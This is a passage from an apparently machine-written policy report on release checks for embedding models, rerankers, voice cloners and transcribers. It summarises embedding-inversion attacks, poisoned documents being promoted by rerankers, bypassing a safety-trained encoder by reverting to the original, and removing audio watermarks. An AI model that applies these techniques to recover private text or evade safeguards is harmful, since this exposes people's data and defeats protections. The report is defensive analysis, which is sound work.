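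The collection was rather artificial, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. BehnamGhader and colleagues warn that retrievers may favour text written by language models, which would make the harmful passages easier to find among Wikipedia articles than on the internet. But people who post harmful material often use slang, code words or another language. A keyword search would miss many of these posts, so the advantage of an embedding model could be larger in practice than in the test.

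Large private archives may be more worrying. A criminal with a stolen email archive could use an embedding model to find messages that hint at an affair or an illness without using any obvious word. Keyword search would work badly for this, and ordinary search engines don't index the archive. BehnamGhader and colleagues mention searches for personal information as a risk they did not investigate. Here too, though, the criminal could use any of the embedding models that are already public.

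The marginal risk of publishing another general-purpose embedding model therefore seems small. A model trained to search technical literature in a dangerous field might be different, because it could be much better than existing tools at finding information that could help someone cause harm. A developer could check this fairly easily by running the same malicious queries through the new model, an older public model and a keyword search. The comparison would also provide the baseline that NTIA's definition of marginal risk lacks for small components.

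### Encoders trained to avoid harmful results

Some researchers have tried to make the encoder itself (the model that turns an input into a vector) safer. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a public OpenAI model that gives pictures and captions comparable vectors, so that people can search for pictures by typing a description.

Their training method keeps an unchanged copy of CLIP as a reference. It uses pairs in which a harmful caption or picture h has a harmless counterpart s showing a similar scene. Training raises two cosine similarities:

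- cos(new(x), old(x)) for any harmless caption or picture x, so that ordinary searches keep working
- cos(new(h), old(s)) for harmful material, so that its vector moves to where the harmless counterpart used to be.

After this training, a search for a violent street scene should return pictures of an ordinary street. The training objective also needs terms that keep pictures matched to their captions. When Poppi and colleagues used cosine terms alone, harmful results for text queries fell to 0%, but every search that started from a harmful picture returned harmful text.

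The researchers tested the full method by running harmful queries against a mix of safe and harmful items and counting how often the top result was harmful. For text queries on the ViSUv2 benchmark, the rate fell from 95.2% with CLIP to 3.5% with ShieldCLIP. The researchers built ViSUv2 and trained ShieldCLIP on another part of it, so the older ViSU benchmark, where the rate fell from 90.9% to 14.4%, is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar material. Image queries improved less, with the rate still at 20.8% on ViSUv2 and 22.6% on ViSU.

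The changes made the encoder somewhat less useful. Its accuracy at recognising dishes in Food-101 dropped from 88.1% to 79.5%, but on several other image collections it stayed within about three points of CLIP or did better.

None of this restrains someone who wants harmful results. Poppi and colleagues made ShieldCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP, which remains available, so a malicious user can download the original instead of working out how to reverse the training. The same would apply to a safety-trained text encoder as long as older encoders performed about as well.

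Safety training does protect people who use a search system that someone else runs. If a picture library for schools adopted ShieldCLIP, pupils could not swap the original encoder back in. Safety training also works in image generators that use CLIP to interpret prompts. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, ShieldCLIP cut the share of harmful images from 38.1% to 3.5% on a set of risky prompts. It is a good product-safety feature, but that is a weak argument for requiring every publisher to train encoders this way.

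### Safety tests of rerankers

Rerankers have had very little published safety testing. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested only embedding models. A reranker would presumably pick out the right harmful passage at least as well as an embedding model, since it is designed to judge relevance more accurately, but that is a guess.

*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a safety test. It studies AI agents that choose from a large library of software tools, which might look up a balance or delete a file. An embedding model picks 100 candidate tools for a task, and a reranker chooses which five the agent sees. Li and colleagues used three language models to rate 6,108 tools from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical), and reviewed the ratings by hand when the models disagreed widely. They then measured the share of the top five tools rated 3 or higher.

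On UltraTool, a library of 2,032 tools, the embedding model alone scored 17.6% on this risk measure, and BM25 scored 19.6%. Adding a reranker to the embedding model gave between 11.9% and 17.9% across eight general-purpose rerankers, so they added almost no risk by this measure and often reduced it a little. But the reranker with the lowest score was also poor at finding relevant tools, so it may have avoided some risky tools only because it missed relevant ones.

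Li and colleagues also built their own reranker. When they trained it for relevance alone, the share of risky tools rose from 17.6% to 18.8%, because some risky tools fit the task well. They then subtracted a penalty:

score = relevance − λ × risk

A larger λ makes the system more cautious. Combined with a rule that normally allows only one riskier tool in the top five, the method reduced the share to 7.3%. But when a task needed a riskier tool, the agent was offered a suitable one only 39.7% of the time, down from 66.0%.

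The ratings are uncertain, since a human expert who checked 150 of them agreed exactly with only 60%. They also depend on the setting. The publisher of a reranker can't know whether "delete file" will apply to a temporary folder or to a company's payroll records, but the company's engineers can find out. The engineers can add a penalty or a rule like this one without changing the embedding model that supplies the candidates.

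Someone may also plant a misleading document in a collection. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) found that rerankers can move such documents up the ranking, although cutting the list short afterwards removes some of them. This risk too depends on who can add documents, which the publisher doesn't control.

### Recovering text from vectors

Leaked text is the better-documented hazard. An inversion attack recovers the original text, or something close to it, from its vector. People often treat vectors as harmless because nobody can read them, so a company may send only vectors to an outside database service, or delete customers' messages and keep the vectors.

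The best-known demonstration is vec2text, introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023). It exactly recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the vectors of GTR-base, an open-weight encoder. It also exactly recovered 60.9% of similarly short web passages from the vectors of an embedding model that OpenAI offered only as a hosted service, but only 8.0% when passages averaged about 81 tokens.

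An imperfect reconstruction can still reveal private information. Morris and colleagues also tested their method on shortened clinical notes containing invented patient names. They recovered only 26% of the notes word for word, but 89% of the full names. They concluded that vectors need the same precautions as the text.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the main experiments and got similar results, including the sharp decline with length. It also recovered some password-like strings, even though such strings have little meaning for an embedding model to capture.

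Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report more recent figures in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. They adapted vec2text to two newer hosted models and compared them with GTR-base on five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each. The samples were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a short question. The table gives the share they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

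| Kind of text | GTR-base (open-weight) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small (hosted) | Mistral mistral-embed (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The 47.4% figure comes from prompts containing health-related words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not from medical records. Many of these prompts may have followed a predictable pattern like "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes also trained each attack only once and give no margins of error.

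The table may understate what a determined attacker could do. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short Wikipedia passages from GTR-base vectors, compared with 9.0% in the table. The two experiments used different training text, and Elaasar and Lopes searched much less thoroughly for each answer. Because results for the same encoder can differ tenfold, no single percentage can describe how private its vectors are.

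### Does publishing the weights make leaks worse?

Publishing weights probably raises this risk only slightly. An attacker first needs to obtain the vectors, usually by breaking into a database or working for the company that stores it. They also generally need to run the same embedding model on their own text, which anyone can do if the weights are open and any paying customer can do if the model is hosted. Elaasar and Lopes recovered more text from the hosted models than from the open-weight model, without access to the hosted models' internals.

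Price is not much of an obstacle either. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million short documents with OpenAI's model cost $35 at 2023 prices. The host could notice a suspicious customer and close the account, but a customer who embeds millions of ordinary web passages looks much like a company building a search engine.

Having the weights saves some time. Elaasar and Lopes trained their attack on GTR-base in about 32 hours, compared with about 61 hours for each hosted model, on the same five graphics processors. They didn't separate the effect of network delays from other differences between the models, so this modest saving is uncertain.

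An encoder that a company keeps entirely to itself would be harder to attack. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reviewed six inversion methods and found that every one requires either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their vectors. Using a public encoder in a search system without disclosing which one gives much less protection. The paper showed that an outsider can often identify the encoder from a list of 13 candidates by looking at which documents the system returns.

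Open weights can also protect privacy, because a clinic that runs the model itself doesn't have to send readable patient notes to a host. For many organisations, this benefit probably outweighs the small advantage that public weights give an attacker.

Several defences exist, and all of them are available to whoever stores the vectors:

- Adding random noise. With a small amount, Morris and colleagues cut the quality of the reconstructed text to 13% of its original score, while search quality fell by only about 2%.
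- Storing the numbers less precisely. Seputis and Langerak found that this reduces leakage while preserving search performance, and consider it simpler than noise.
- Adding noise selectively. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, let the data's owner choose what to hide, such as names or illnesses. Their method estimates which parts of a vector carry that information and adds most of the noise there.

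An attacker who knew about the noise might train on noisy vectors and recover some of the lost accuracy. Morris and colleagues describe their defence only as a way to stop naive attacks. Access controls are therefore still necessary. Voice and face data also need them because the vectors can identify a person even if nobody reconstructs the recording or photograph.

### Checks for publishers and for operators

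The publisher of an embedding model can't see the collections that people will search with it, so whoever runs the search system is responsible for most of the checks. That operator decides which documents go in and who may search them, and can leave out or restrict a document that is too dangerous or too private for some users. These controls work with any embedding model and any reranker.

Operators should also give vectors the same access controls and retention rules as the source text, as Elaasar and Lopes recommend. A company that deletes a customer's messages should delete the vectors as well, and an employee who may not read a personnel file shouldn't be able to download its vector. An operator who adds noise to vectors or reduces their precision should measure the effect on both search and leakage, because published results come from other data.

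Publishers can still help by warning operators about inversion attacks in one sentence of the model card. A popular embedding model may have thousands of operators, many of whom have never heard of these attacks. None of the three embedding cards in the sample of ten contains such a warning. If a model is built on a safety-trained chat model, the publisher could also state in the card that the chat model's refusals don't carry over to search. A publisher that advertises an encoder as safe should publish the test results, preferably on data from another team, and report how the safety training affected ordinary performance.

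Requiring every publisher to report an inversion score would be less helpful. Scores vary so much with text length and the attacker's effort that a low one could mislead people into leaving their vectors unprotected.

Malicious operators are the hardest to stop. Someone who searches a stolen archive on their own computer will ignore the model card and won't install filters. The publisher can keep a particular model from them only by not releasing the weights, and that matters only if the model is clearly better for the purpose than those already available. The most useful safety test to ask of a publisher is therefore comparing the model with an older encoder and a keyword search. For most embedding models and rerankers, this would take far less work than the tests Thinking Machines ran on Inkling.

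## Why are voice-cloning models held back, and does it work?

Developers hold back voice-cloning models mainly to prevent impersonation. A criminal can use one to phone a victim and sound like her son, whereas a criminal with an embedding model still has to find something worth reading. Some companies have kept whole models private, and others have published everything except the part that copies voices. Both approaches give developers control over their own models, but they do much less to prevent voice fraud in general, because since January 2026 anyone has been able to download a cloner that is clearly more convincing than earlier open ones.

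### How a synthesiser copies a voice

Mistral AI's *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model that needs only a text to read and 3 to 30 seconds of someone's speech. It works in four steps:

1. The voice encoder divides the recording into frames, 12.5 per second, and describes each frame with 37 whole numbers called tokens. One token mostly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 capture how it sounds.
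2. A language model takes in these tokens followed by the text. It produces one content token for each frame of new speech, until it outputs a marker for the end.
3. A smaller network adds the 36 sound tokens for each frame, starting from random noise and refining it in eight passes.
4. A decoder turns the tokens into a sound wave.

A content token has 8,192 possible values and a sound token has 21, so the encoder's description of a voice takes up

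12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 2,140 bits per second

At that rate, three seconds of speech come to about 800 bytes, roughly as much as a paragraph of plain text.

Mistral AI trained the model on pairs of clips. The model received the first clip and a transcript of the second, and had to produce the second. It can therefore copy a new speaker without further training. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar model. Its users can either have an encoder summarise the voice in a single vector, or supply the recording with its transcript and let the model continue in the same voice.

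The later steps work without the encoder as long as someone supplies the voice tokens. A developer can run the encoder on recordings of people who have agreed, publish the results as preset voices, and keep the encoder private. Users can then make those voices say anything but cannot add a voice of their own. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its guide to *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* warns that the public version stops with an error if a user supplies a recording, because the encoder's weights are missing.

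Leaving the encoder out of a release may not prevent voice cloning permanently, because someone with enough skill might be able to train a replacement. A developer who relies on this protection should first try to build a replacement encoder.

### Models that stayed private

Developers have withheld voice-cloning models since at least 2019. That year, the Toronto start-up Dessa built an imitation of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice but did not release the model, warning that such technology could help someone impersonate a politician to sway an election (Croucher, 2026, *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*). Meta announced its Voicebox model in 2023 without publishing the weights, also citing the risk of misuse.

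The best-documented case is OpenAI's Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates the first version to late 2022. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT from September 2023, and two months later offered developers six preset voices based on recordings by actors. In March 2024 it let a small group of partners create custom voices, provided they obtained the speaker's explicit approval and told listeners that the voice was artificial.

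OpenAI also meant the preview as a warning, and one of its stated aims was to get banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Giving institutions time to prepare is probably the best argument for holding back a model that others will soon match, since a delay of a year or two is useful if institutions use it to fix such weaknesses.

OpenAI still offers voice cloning only through a hosted service, and only to "eligible customers". It requires two recordings from the same person. One is the sample to copy. In the other, the speaker reads a set sentence that gives OpenAI permission to create a synthetic version of the voice, and the request fails if the wording differs at all. An impersonator with only a clip from social media would not have the consent recording. They might try to fake one with another cloning tool, but OpenAI could still close their account.

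In July 2024, Microsoft also held back VALL-E 2, which could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. It kept the model for research because of the risk of impersonation, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns*. In August 2025, Microsoft released a different synthesiser with open weights and soon regretted it.

### Releases without the voice encoder

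Kyutai tried a compromise in July 2025 with Kyutai TTS, which bases its voice on a 10-second sample. It published the synthesiser but not the voice encoder, "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually". Users got hundreds of ready-made voices from existing speech collections, and people could anonymously donate their own.

Releasing a synthesiser with preset voices but withholding voice cloning is sensible, because most uses don't require a particular person's voice. A navigation app or a screen reader works just as well with a preset. The developer gives up relatively little usefulness by removing the feature that impersonators need most. Scammers can still use a preset voice to read out a script, but they could already do that with any synthesiser of the past decade.

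Mistral AI released Voxtral TTS on 26 March 2026 with the same part missing. The public version has 20 preset voices, while Mistral AI offers cloning from three seconds of speech as a hosted service. Readers of the announcement could easily have missed this difference. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) described the model that day as highly adaptable to new voices, which is true of the full model.

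Safety may not be the main reason for this arrangement. Mistral AI's card for *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* does not present the missing encoder as a precaution, and it directs people who want other voices to the company's AI Studio. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* adds that earlier Voxtral models had a licence allowing commercial use, whereas businesses pay $0.016 per 1,000 characters to use this one. A wish to protect revenue would be enough to explain both choices.

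A company can hold back a voice-cloning model both for safety and to protect sales, because a paid service also lets it see what customers do and ban those who abuse it. Checking for consent is a fair test of whether the restriction does more than protect sales, and OpenAI's service does check. Kyutai asked for donated voices instead of selling customisation, so safety more likely explains its July 2025 decision to hold back its voice-cloning model.

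### VibeVoice's release and withdrawal

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. On 5 September, Microsoft reported that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not give details.

Microsoft has changed its account of its response. In December 2025, the *VibeVoice* page still had the original notice, in which Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer can meet that condition for a model that people run on their own computers. The later version of the page says only that Microsoft removed the speech-synthesis code.

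The withdrawal was also incomplete. The file list for Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* shows that the smaller model's weights were still on the company's Hugging Face page in August 2026, about a year after release. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-TTS* lists a larger version's download as disabled. Removing the code makes the weights less convenient to use, but anyone who saved a copy in the first 11 days can still use it.

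Microsoft was more careful with its next synthesiser, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, in December 2025. It supplied the voices only in encoded form, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who needed a custom voice to contact the team. Kyutai had done essentially the same five months earlier. If Microsoft had done this in August, it would probably have avoided much of the misuse without withdrawing anything.

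### Open cloners

In January 2026, by contrast, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which clones voices on the user's own computer, as Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* confirms. That page does not explain why Kyutai released in January what it had withheld in July. The new model has only 100 million parameters and, according to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, generates speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air's processor, without a graphics card.

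Kyutai gated the download of *Pocket TTS*, and a copy of the model page shows that users have to log in and accept conditions first. The terms prohibit impersonation, fraudulent calls and cloning without "explicit and lawful consent". However, the software doesn't check whose voice is in the recording being cloned. Ungated copies of gated or withdrawn voice-cloning weights have also appeared online.

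In the same month, Qwen released Qwen3-TTS under Apache 2.0, including versions that clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Qwen trained it on more than five million hours of speech in 10 languages. Open voice-cloning models, including Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, existed before either release.

### Can people tell clones from real voices?

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with the three older models. Listeners heard two clips with the same words, one real and one cloned, and were asked which was real. They would pick a perfect clone half the time. The study also ran the clips through AASIST, a freely available fake-speech detector. The table gives the results for recordings of ordinary meetings, with 100 pairs per model.

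| Cloner | Listeners chose the clone as real | Detector flagged the clone | Detector flagged the real recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, from a voice vector | 35.6% | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3-TTS, from a recording and transcript | 27.0% | 13% | 17% |
| Chatterbox | 9.0% | 24% | 19% |
| XTTS-v2 | 6.0% | 89% | 17% |
| F5-TTS | 1.0% | 36% | 14% |

Only three people listened, all from the same workplace, so the exact percentages could differ a lot with other listeners. But the gap between 9% and 27% is large enough to take seriously.

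The test probably understates the danger in a real call. These listeners knew that one clip was fake and could replay both. Someone who picks up the phone has nothing to compare the voice with, may be frightened, and usually isn't thinking about AI. The listeners also relied heavily on clues such as background voices and microphone noise, which the clones lacked. A caller could add some background noise, and a poor phone line would hide other flaws.

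Software did not make up for the listeners' mistakes. On the meeting recordings, the detector flagged real speech as fake more often than it flagged Qwen3-TTS clones. It did worst on air-traffic-control radio, labelling 99% of genuine transmissions as fake. Baroudi and colleagues used the detector as published, with training data from 2019, so a newer or retrained one might do better. But a small bank or a police force that downloads a free detector could easily end up with one this unreliable.

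These results complicate the usual argument that withholding a model is pointless because other voice cloners exist. When Kyutai withheld its encoder in July 2025, the open alternatives included Chatterbox, which fooled these listeners only 9% of the time. Nobody seems to have run the same test on Kyutai TTS, but if it was much more convincing, withholding the encoder may have kept a better tool from impersonators for about six months. By the time Mistral AI left out Voxtral's encoder in March 2026, Qwen3-TTS had been public for two months, so withholding it probably added little protection.

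Developers usually report speaker similarity, which measures how closely a cloned voice matches the sample, but a high score doesn't mean the clone is convincing. Kyutai reported 77.1 for its model in English, compared with 70.3 for Chatterbox and 82.5 for another synthesiser, CSM. In the tests by Baroudi and colleagues, F5-TTS had the best speaker score on the meeting recordings but fooled almost nobody. Unnatural timing or flat emotion can reveal a clone even when the voice matches.

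### Evidence of harm

The most detailed official figures come from the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost to all reported internet crime. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

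Most of this money had little to do with copied voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million to investment scams, which can use AI in many ways. The category closest to voice cloning is the "distress scam", where a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. SecureWorld's *FBI* puts those losses at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the AI-related total. Businesses lost another $30 million or more to fraudulent payment requests that used AI-written emails or cloned voices, but that figure doesn't separate the two.

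The true losses are certainly higher, because many victims never report a fraud, and those who believed the voice may not realise it was a clone. iTnews reports that the FBI warned its AI figures could be too low. But even if distress scams cost 20 times the reported amount, the total would be about $100 million, much less than the $798 million that Americans reported losing to people posing as government officials, most of whom don't need to sound like a particular person.

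Impersonation can do political as well as financial harm. Croucher describes robocalls that imitated President Biden two days before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. The consultant responsible said they cost $150 to make. In 2025 someone used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and approached five officials, including three foreign ministers. Both cases came before Qwen3-TTS and Pocket TTS, so neither depended on those models.

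None of these totals separates open-weight models from hosted services, so they can't show how much open release contributed. They also cover a year when the most convincing open cloners weren't yet available. A sharp rise in distress-scam losses in the FBI's figures for 2026 would be some evidence that the January releases mattered, although hosted cloners have also improved.

An impersonator who runs an open-weight model avoids a hosted service's monitoring and bans, and pays almost nothing for each extra phone call. Both advantages matter most to organised groups that make thousands of calls. For a single call to one family, a hosted service with weak checks would work just as well.

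### People who have lost their speech

Restrictions on cloning also affect people with good reasons to use it. Motor neurone disease, strokes and throat surgery can take away someone's speech. A voice cloner can let them speak through a computer in something like their own voice, and an old voicemail or home video may provide enough audio.

Because Kyutai TTS offers only preset voices, someone who wanted to use it in their own voice would have to donate a recording to the public collection, and then anyone else could use the voice too. OpenAI's consent check is a harder obstacle because the speaker has to read a set sentence aloud. This stops impersonators, but under the standard procedure it also excludes people who have already lost their speech, who are some of the people who would benefit most from voice cloning.

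A fully released model suits them much better. Pocket TTS runs on an ordinary laptop, so a user could speak without an internet connection or a subscription and keep the recording private. The model copies the sample's sound quality as well as the voice, so Kyutai recommends cleaning up the recording first.

A developer that withholds its encoder could offer managed access to hospitals and speech therapists, who know their patients and can confirm whose voice is in a recording. The therapist would encode the voice once, and the patient could then use it indefinitely with the public synthesiser. This would take some administration, but far fewer people need the encoder than want a synthesiser.

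### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies audio as synthetic. In the simplest kind, the software uses a secret key to generate a long pattern w of +1s and −1s, and adds a faint copy of it to the sound. If x is the original audio and a is the strength of the mark, the published audio is

y = x + a·w

Someone with the key can check for the mark by multiplying each of the N samples of y by the matching entry of w and taking the average:

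(1/N) Σ yᵢwᵢ = (1/N) Σ xᵢwᵢ + a

Speech is unrelated to the secret pattern, so the positive and negative products in the first term nearly cancel, leaving about s/√N, where s is the typical size of a sample. Ten seconds of audio at 24,000 samples per second gives N = 240,000, so the remainder is about 0.002s. A mark with 1% of the strength of the speech contributes 0.01s, five times as much, so the detector can find it. Practical systems also shape the pattern so that louder sounds hide it, and many use neural networks to add and detect it.

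The model card for Microsoft's open *VibeVoice 1.5B* lists an inaudible watermark that lets others verify where the audio came from, along with a spoken announcement that AI generated it.

Kyutai left watermarks out of its July 2025 model for two reasons. Users of an open model can easily switch the watermark off, since it is often a final step in software that they control. Kyutai also found in early experiments that existing watermarks disappeared when it compressed the audio with its own speech codec and then restored it. Such a codec keeps only what is needed to reproduce the speech, so it is likely to discard a faint pattern that listeners can't hear. Voxtral's codec, for instance, reduces 16-bit audio to less than a hundredth of its size.

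Kyutai is right that a watermark won't stop a determined impersonator. But most people never change default settings, so a watermark could still help a platform label ordinary synthetic audio, or help a journalist trace a clip that someone made as a joke and others took seriously. The danger is that people will treat a missing watermark as proof that a recording is real.

Watermarks are more useful on hosted services, where the company adds the mark before the customer receives the audio. OpenAI did this with Voice Engine. A customer could try to remove the mark but couldn't turn it off.

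The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of synthetic audio, which Baroudi and colleagues consider more dependable than detection. That is true for companies that follow the law. When a caller claims to be a relative, the FBI's advice to agree on a secret family word is probably more useful, because it works however good the clone is.

### Testing a cloner before release

Developers could find out with fairly little effort whether holding back an encoder is worthwhile. Baroudi and colleagues needed only three people without special training, who listened for about 12 hours in total. A developer could run the same kind of test on its new model and on the most convincing cloner already public. The difference in how often the two fool listeners would be a direct estimate of what the release adds.

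The test recordings should resemble the likely misuse. Baroudi and colleagues found that the type of recording explained 63% of the variation in their combined quality score and the choice of model only 15%, so good results on audiobook-style speech are weak evidence about phone calls. Including listeners who hear a single clip without a warning that it might be fake would also help. Automated tests can't yet replace human listeners. When the researchers used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge the same meeting recordings, it caught most of the clones that had fooled people, and on one set of recordings it changed its answer for up to 43% of pairs when they swapped the order of the clips.

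If a new voice-cloning model is no better than one already public, withholding its encoder mostly inconveniences honest users. If it is clearly better, the developer can still publish the synthesiser with preset voices and withhold the encoder until other models perform as well.

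## Do models that transcribe, identify or classify need release checks?

Most of these models need accuracy tests more than the misuse tests that suit a voice cloner. A transcriber can put invented words into a medical record, a face recogniser can match an innocent shopper to a thief, and a safety classifier can miss a threat. Published test results help honest users avoid such mistakes, but they don't stop someone from using an accurate model to track people. For a few identification models, that risk is a reason to withhold the weights.

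### How a transcriber invents words

A speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time. The decoder chooses each token using both the sound and the text so far:

P(transcript | sound) = P(w₁ | sound) × P(w₂ | w₁, sound) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, sound) × …

Clear speech narrows down the next word much more than a pause or a burst of music does. During pauses and music, the decoder therefore tends to produce text that was common in its training data. Whisper was trained on audio and transcripts collected from the internet, according to a copy of its model card on Mintlify. That probably explains why it sometimes adds "Thank you for watching" when nobody is talking.

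Whisper has the information it would need to output no text when there is no speech. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that signals inside its decoder clearly separate speech from other sounds, even though the model produces confident text for both.

### The 2023 tests of Whisper

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large outside test for invented text. The researchers used recorded interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds and ran them through OpenAI's hosted Whisper service twice in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words.

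The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one of these, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April transcript added a sentence about a mixing bowl, and its May transcript added one about egg wash. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a fake web address.

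The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses are a likely reason, because recordings of speakers with aphasia contained no speech for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the other group.

At a rate of 1.4%, the transcript of a 15-minute medical appointment, which contains 90 ten-second segments, would have more than one invented passage on average. The test may also have undercounted inventions, since it missed any that came out the same both times.

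When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through the service again in December 2023, only 12 still resulted in invented text. The improvement probably came from an update the month before. Customers of a hosted service get such a fix automatically, but people who run their own copy have to install it.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from five other companies and found no invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison favoured the other services, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed and never looked for segments on which the others did.

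### Newer transcribers

Later tests found the same fault in other developers' models. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA models on recordings of company earnings calls. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked any transcribed words with no counterpart in the sound. Each model invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips. The researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed, so these rates are much higher than a typical user would see. The severity ratings are more informative. For at least six of the seven models, a language model classified over a quarter of the inventions as seriously changing the meaning.

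Tests on audio without speech are simpler, because any text in the transcript is an error. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues ran such a test on Whisper, then reduced the errors by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result for the same model. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) introduces a recogniser for whispered speech, unrelated to OpenAI's Whisper, and compares it with several recent recognisers.

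| Model | Source | Speech-free clips that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Aparin and colleagues | 86.88% |
| Whisper large-v3, adjusted | Aparin and colleagues | 27.33% |
| FunASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
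| Whisper-Aware LLM | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 4.5% |

The two results for unmodified Whisper large-v3 differ by a factor of two, so readers can't rank models by comparing figures from different test sets. A publisher that chose its own test clips could make almost any transcriber look accurate.

The fault is at least largely fixable. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that retraining cut invented text on speech-free audio by more than 80% without making transcription of real speech less accurate. Some recent general models that accept audio also seem to handle silence well. In one anecdotal example from *MECAT*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no speech in a silent clip, while the older Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy".

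Testing matters most for models that other developers build on. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from transcripts written by Whisper, so they could inherit its faults.

### Tests for a transcriber's publisher

An average word error rate can hide invented text, because an invented eight-word sentence adds only 0.8 percentage points to the rate for a 1,000-word transcript. The rate is undefined for a silent recording, because the formula would divide by zero. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%.

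A publisher should therefore report a separate figure for silence, music and background noise. This probably takes less work than any other useful check for the components in this report, since nobody has to write reference transcripts or listen to the results. Long pauses within real speech need their own test, and someone has to listen to those recordings because software can't yet check them reliably. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the affected transcripts, and only 53.9% of its warnings were correct.

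Developers should also report accuracy separately for each language, for major accents and, where possible, for people with speech impairments. Cohere's transcriber supports 14 languages, so its language figures would fit in a 14-row table. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the model as consistently strong across accents, speaking styles and noisy environments. Customers need separate figures for each to check a claim like that.

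Medical transcription deserves its own test, because hospitals use general transcribers whether or not the publisher intended it. Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper had invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics", and that medical centres were using such tools despite OpenAI's advice against using Whisper for important decisions. A medical test could cover drug names, doses and words like "no" that reverse a diagnosis. Another option is a specialised model such as MedASR, which Google trained on about 5,000 hours of medical dictation and conversations (Slator, *Google Launches MedASR, an Open Medical Speech-to-Text Model*) and releases under dedicated terms for health AI (Google, *MedASR Model Card*).

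Poor test results would rarely justify withholding a transcription model, because users would choose another, which might be worse and have no published tests. Microsoft seems to have considered transcription less hazardous than speech synthesis, since it released a VibeVoice transcription model in January 2026, four months after removing the synthesis code.

### False matches in face and speaker recognition

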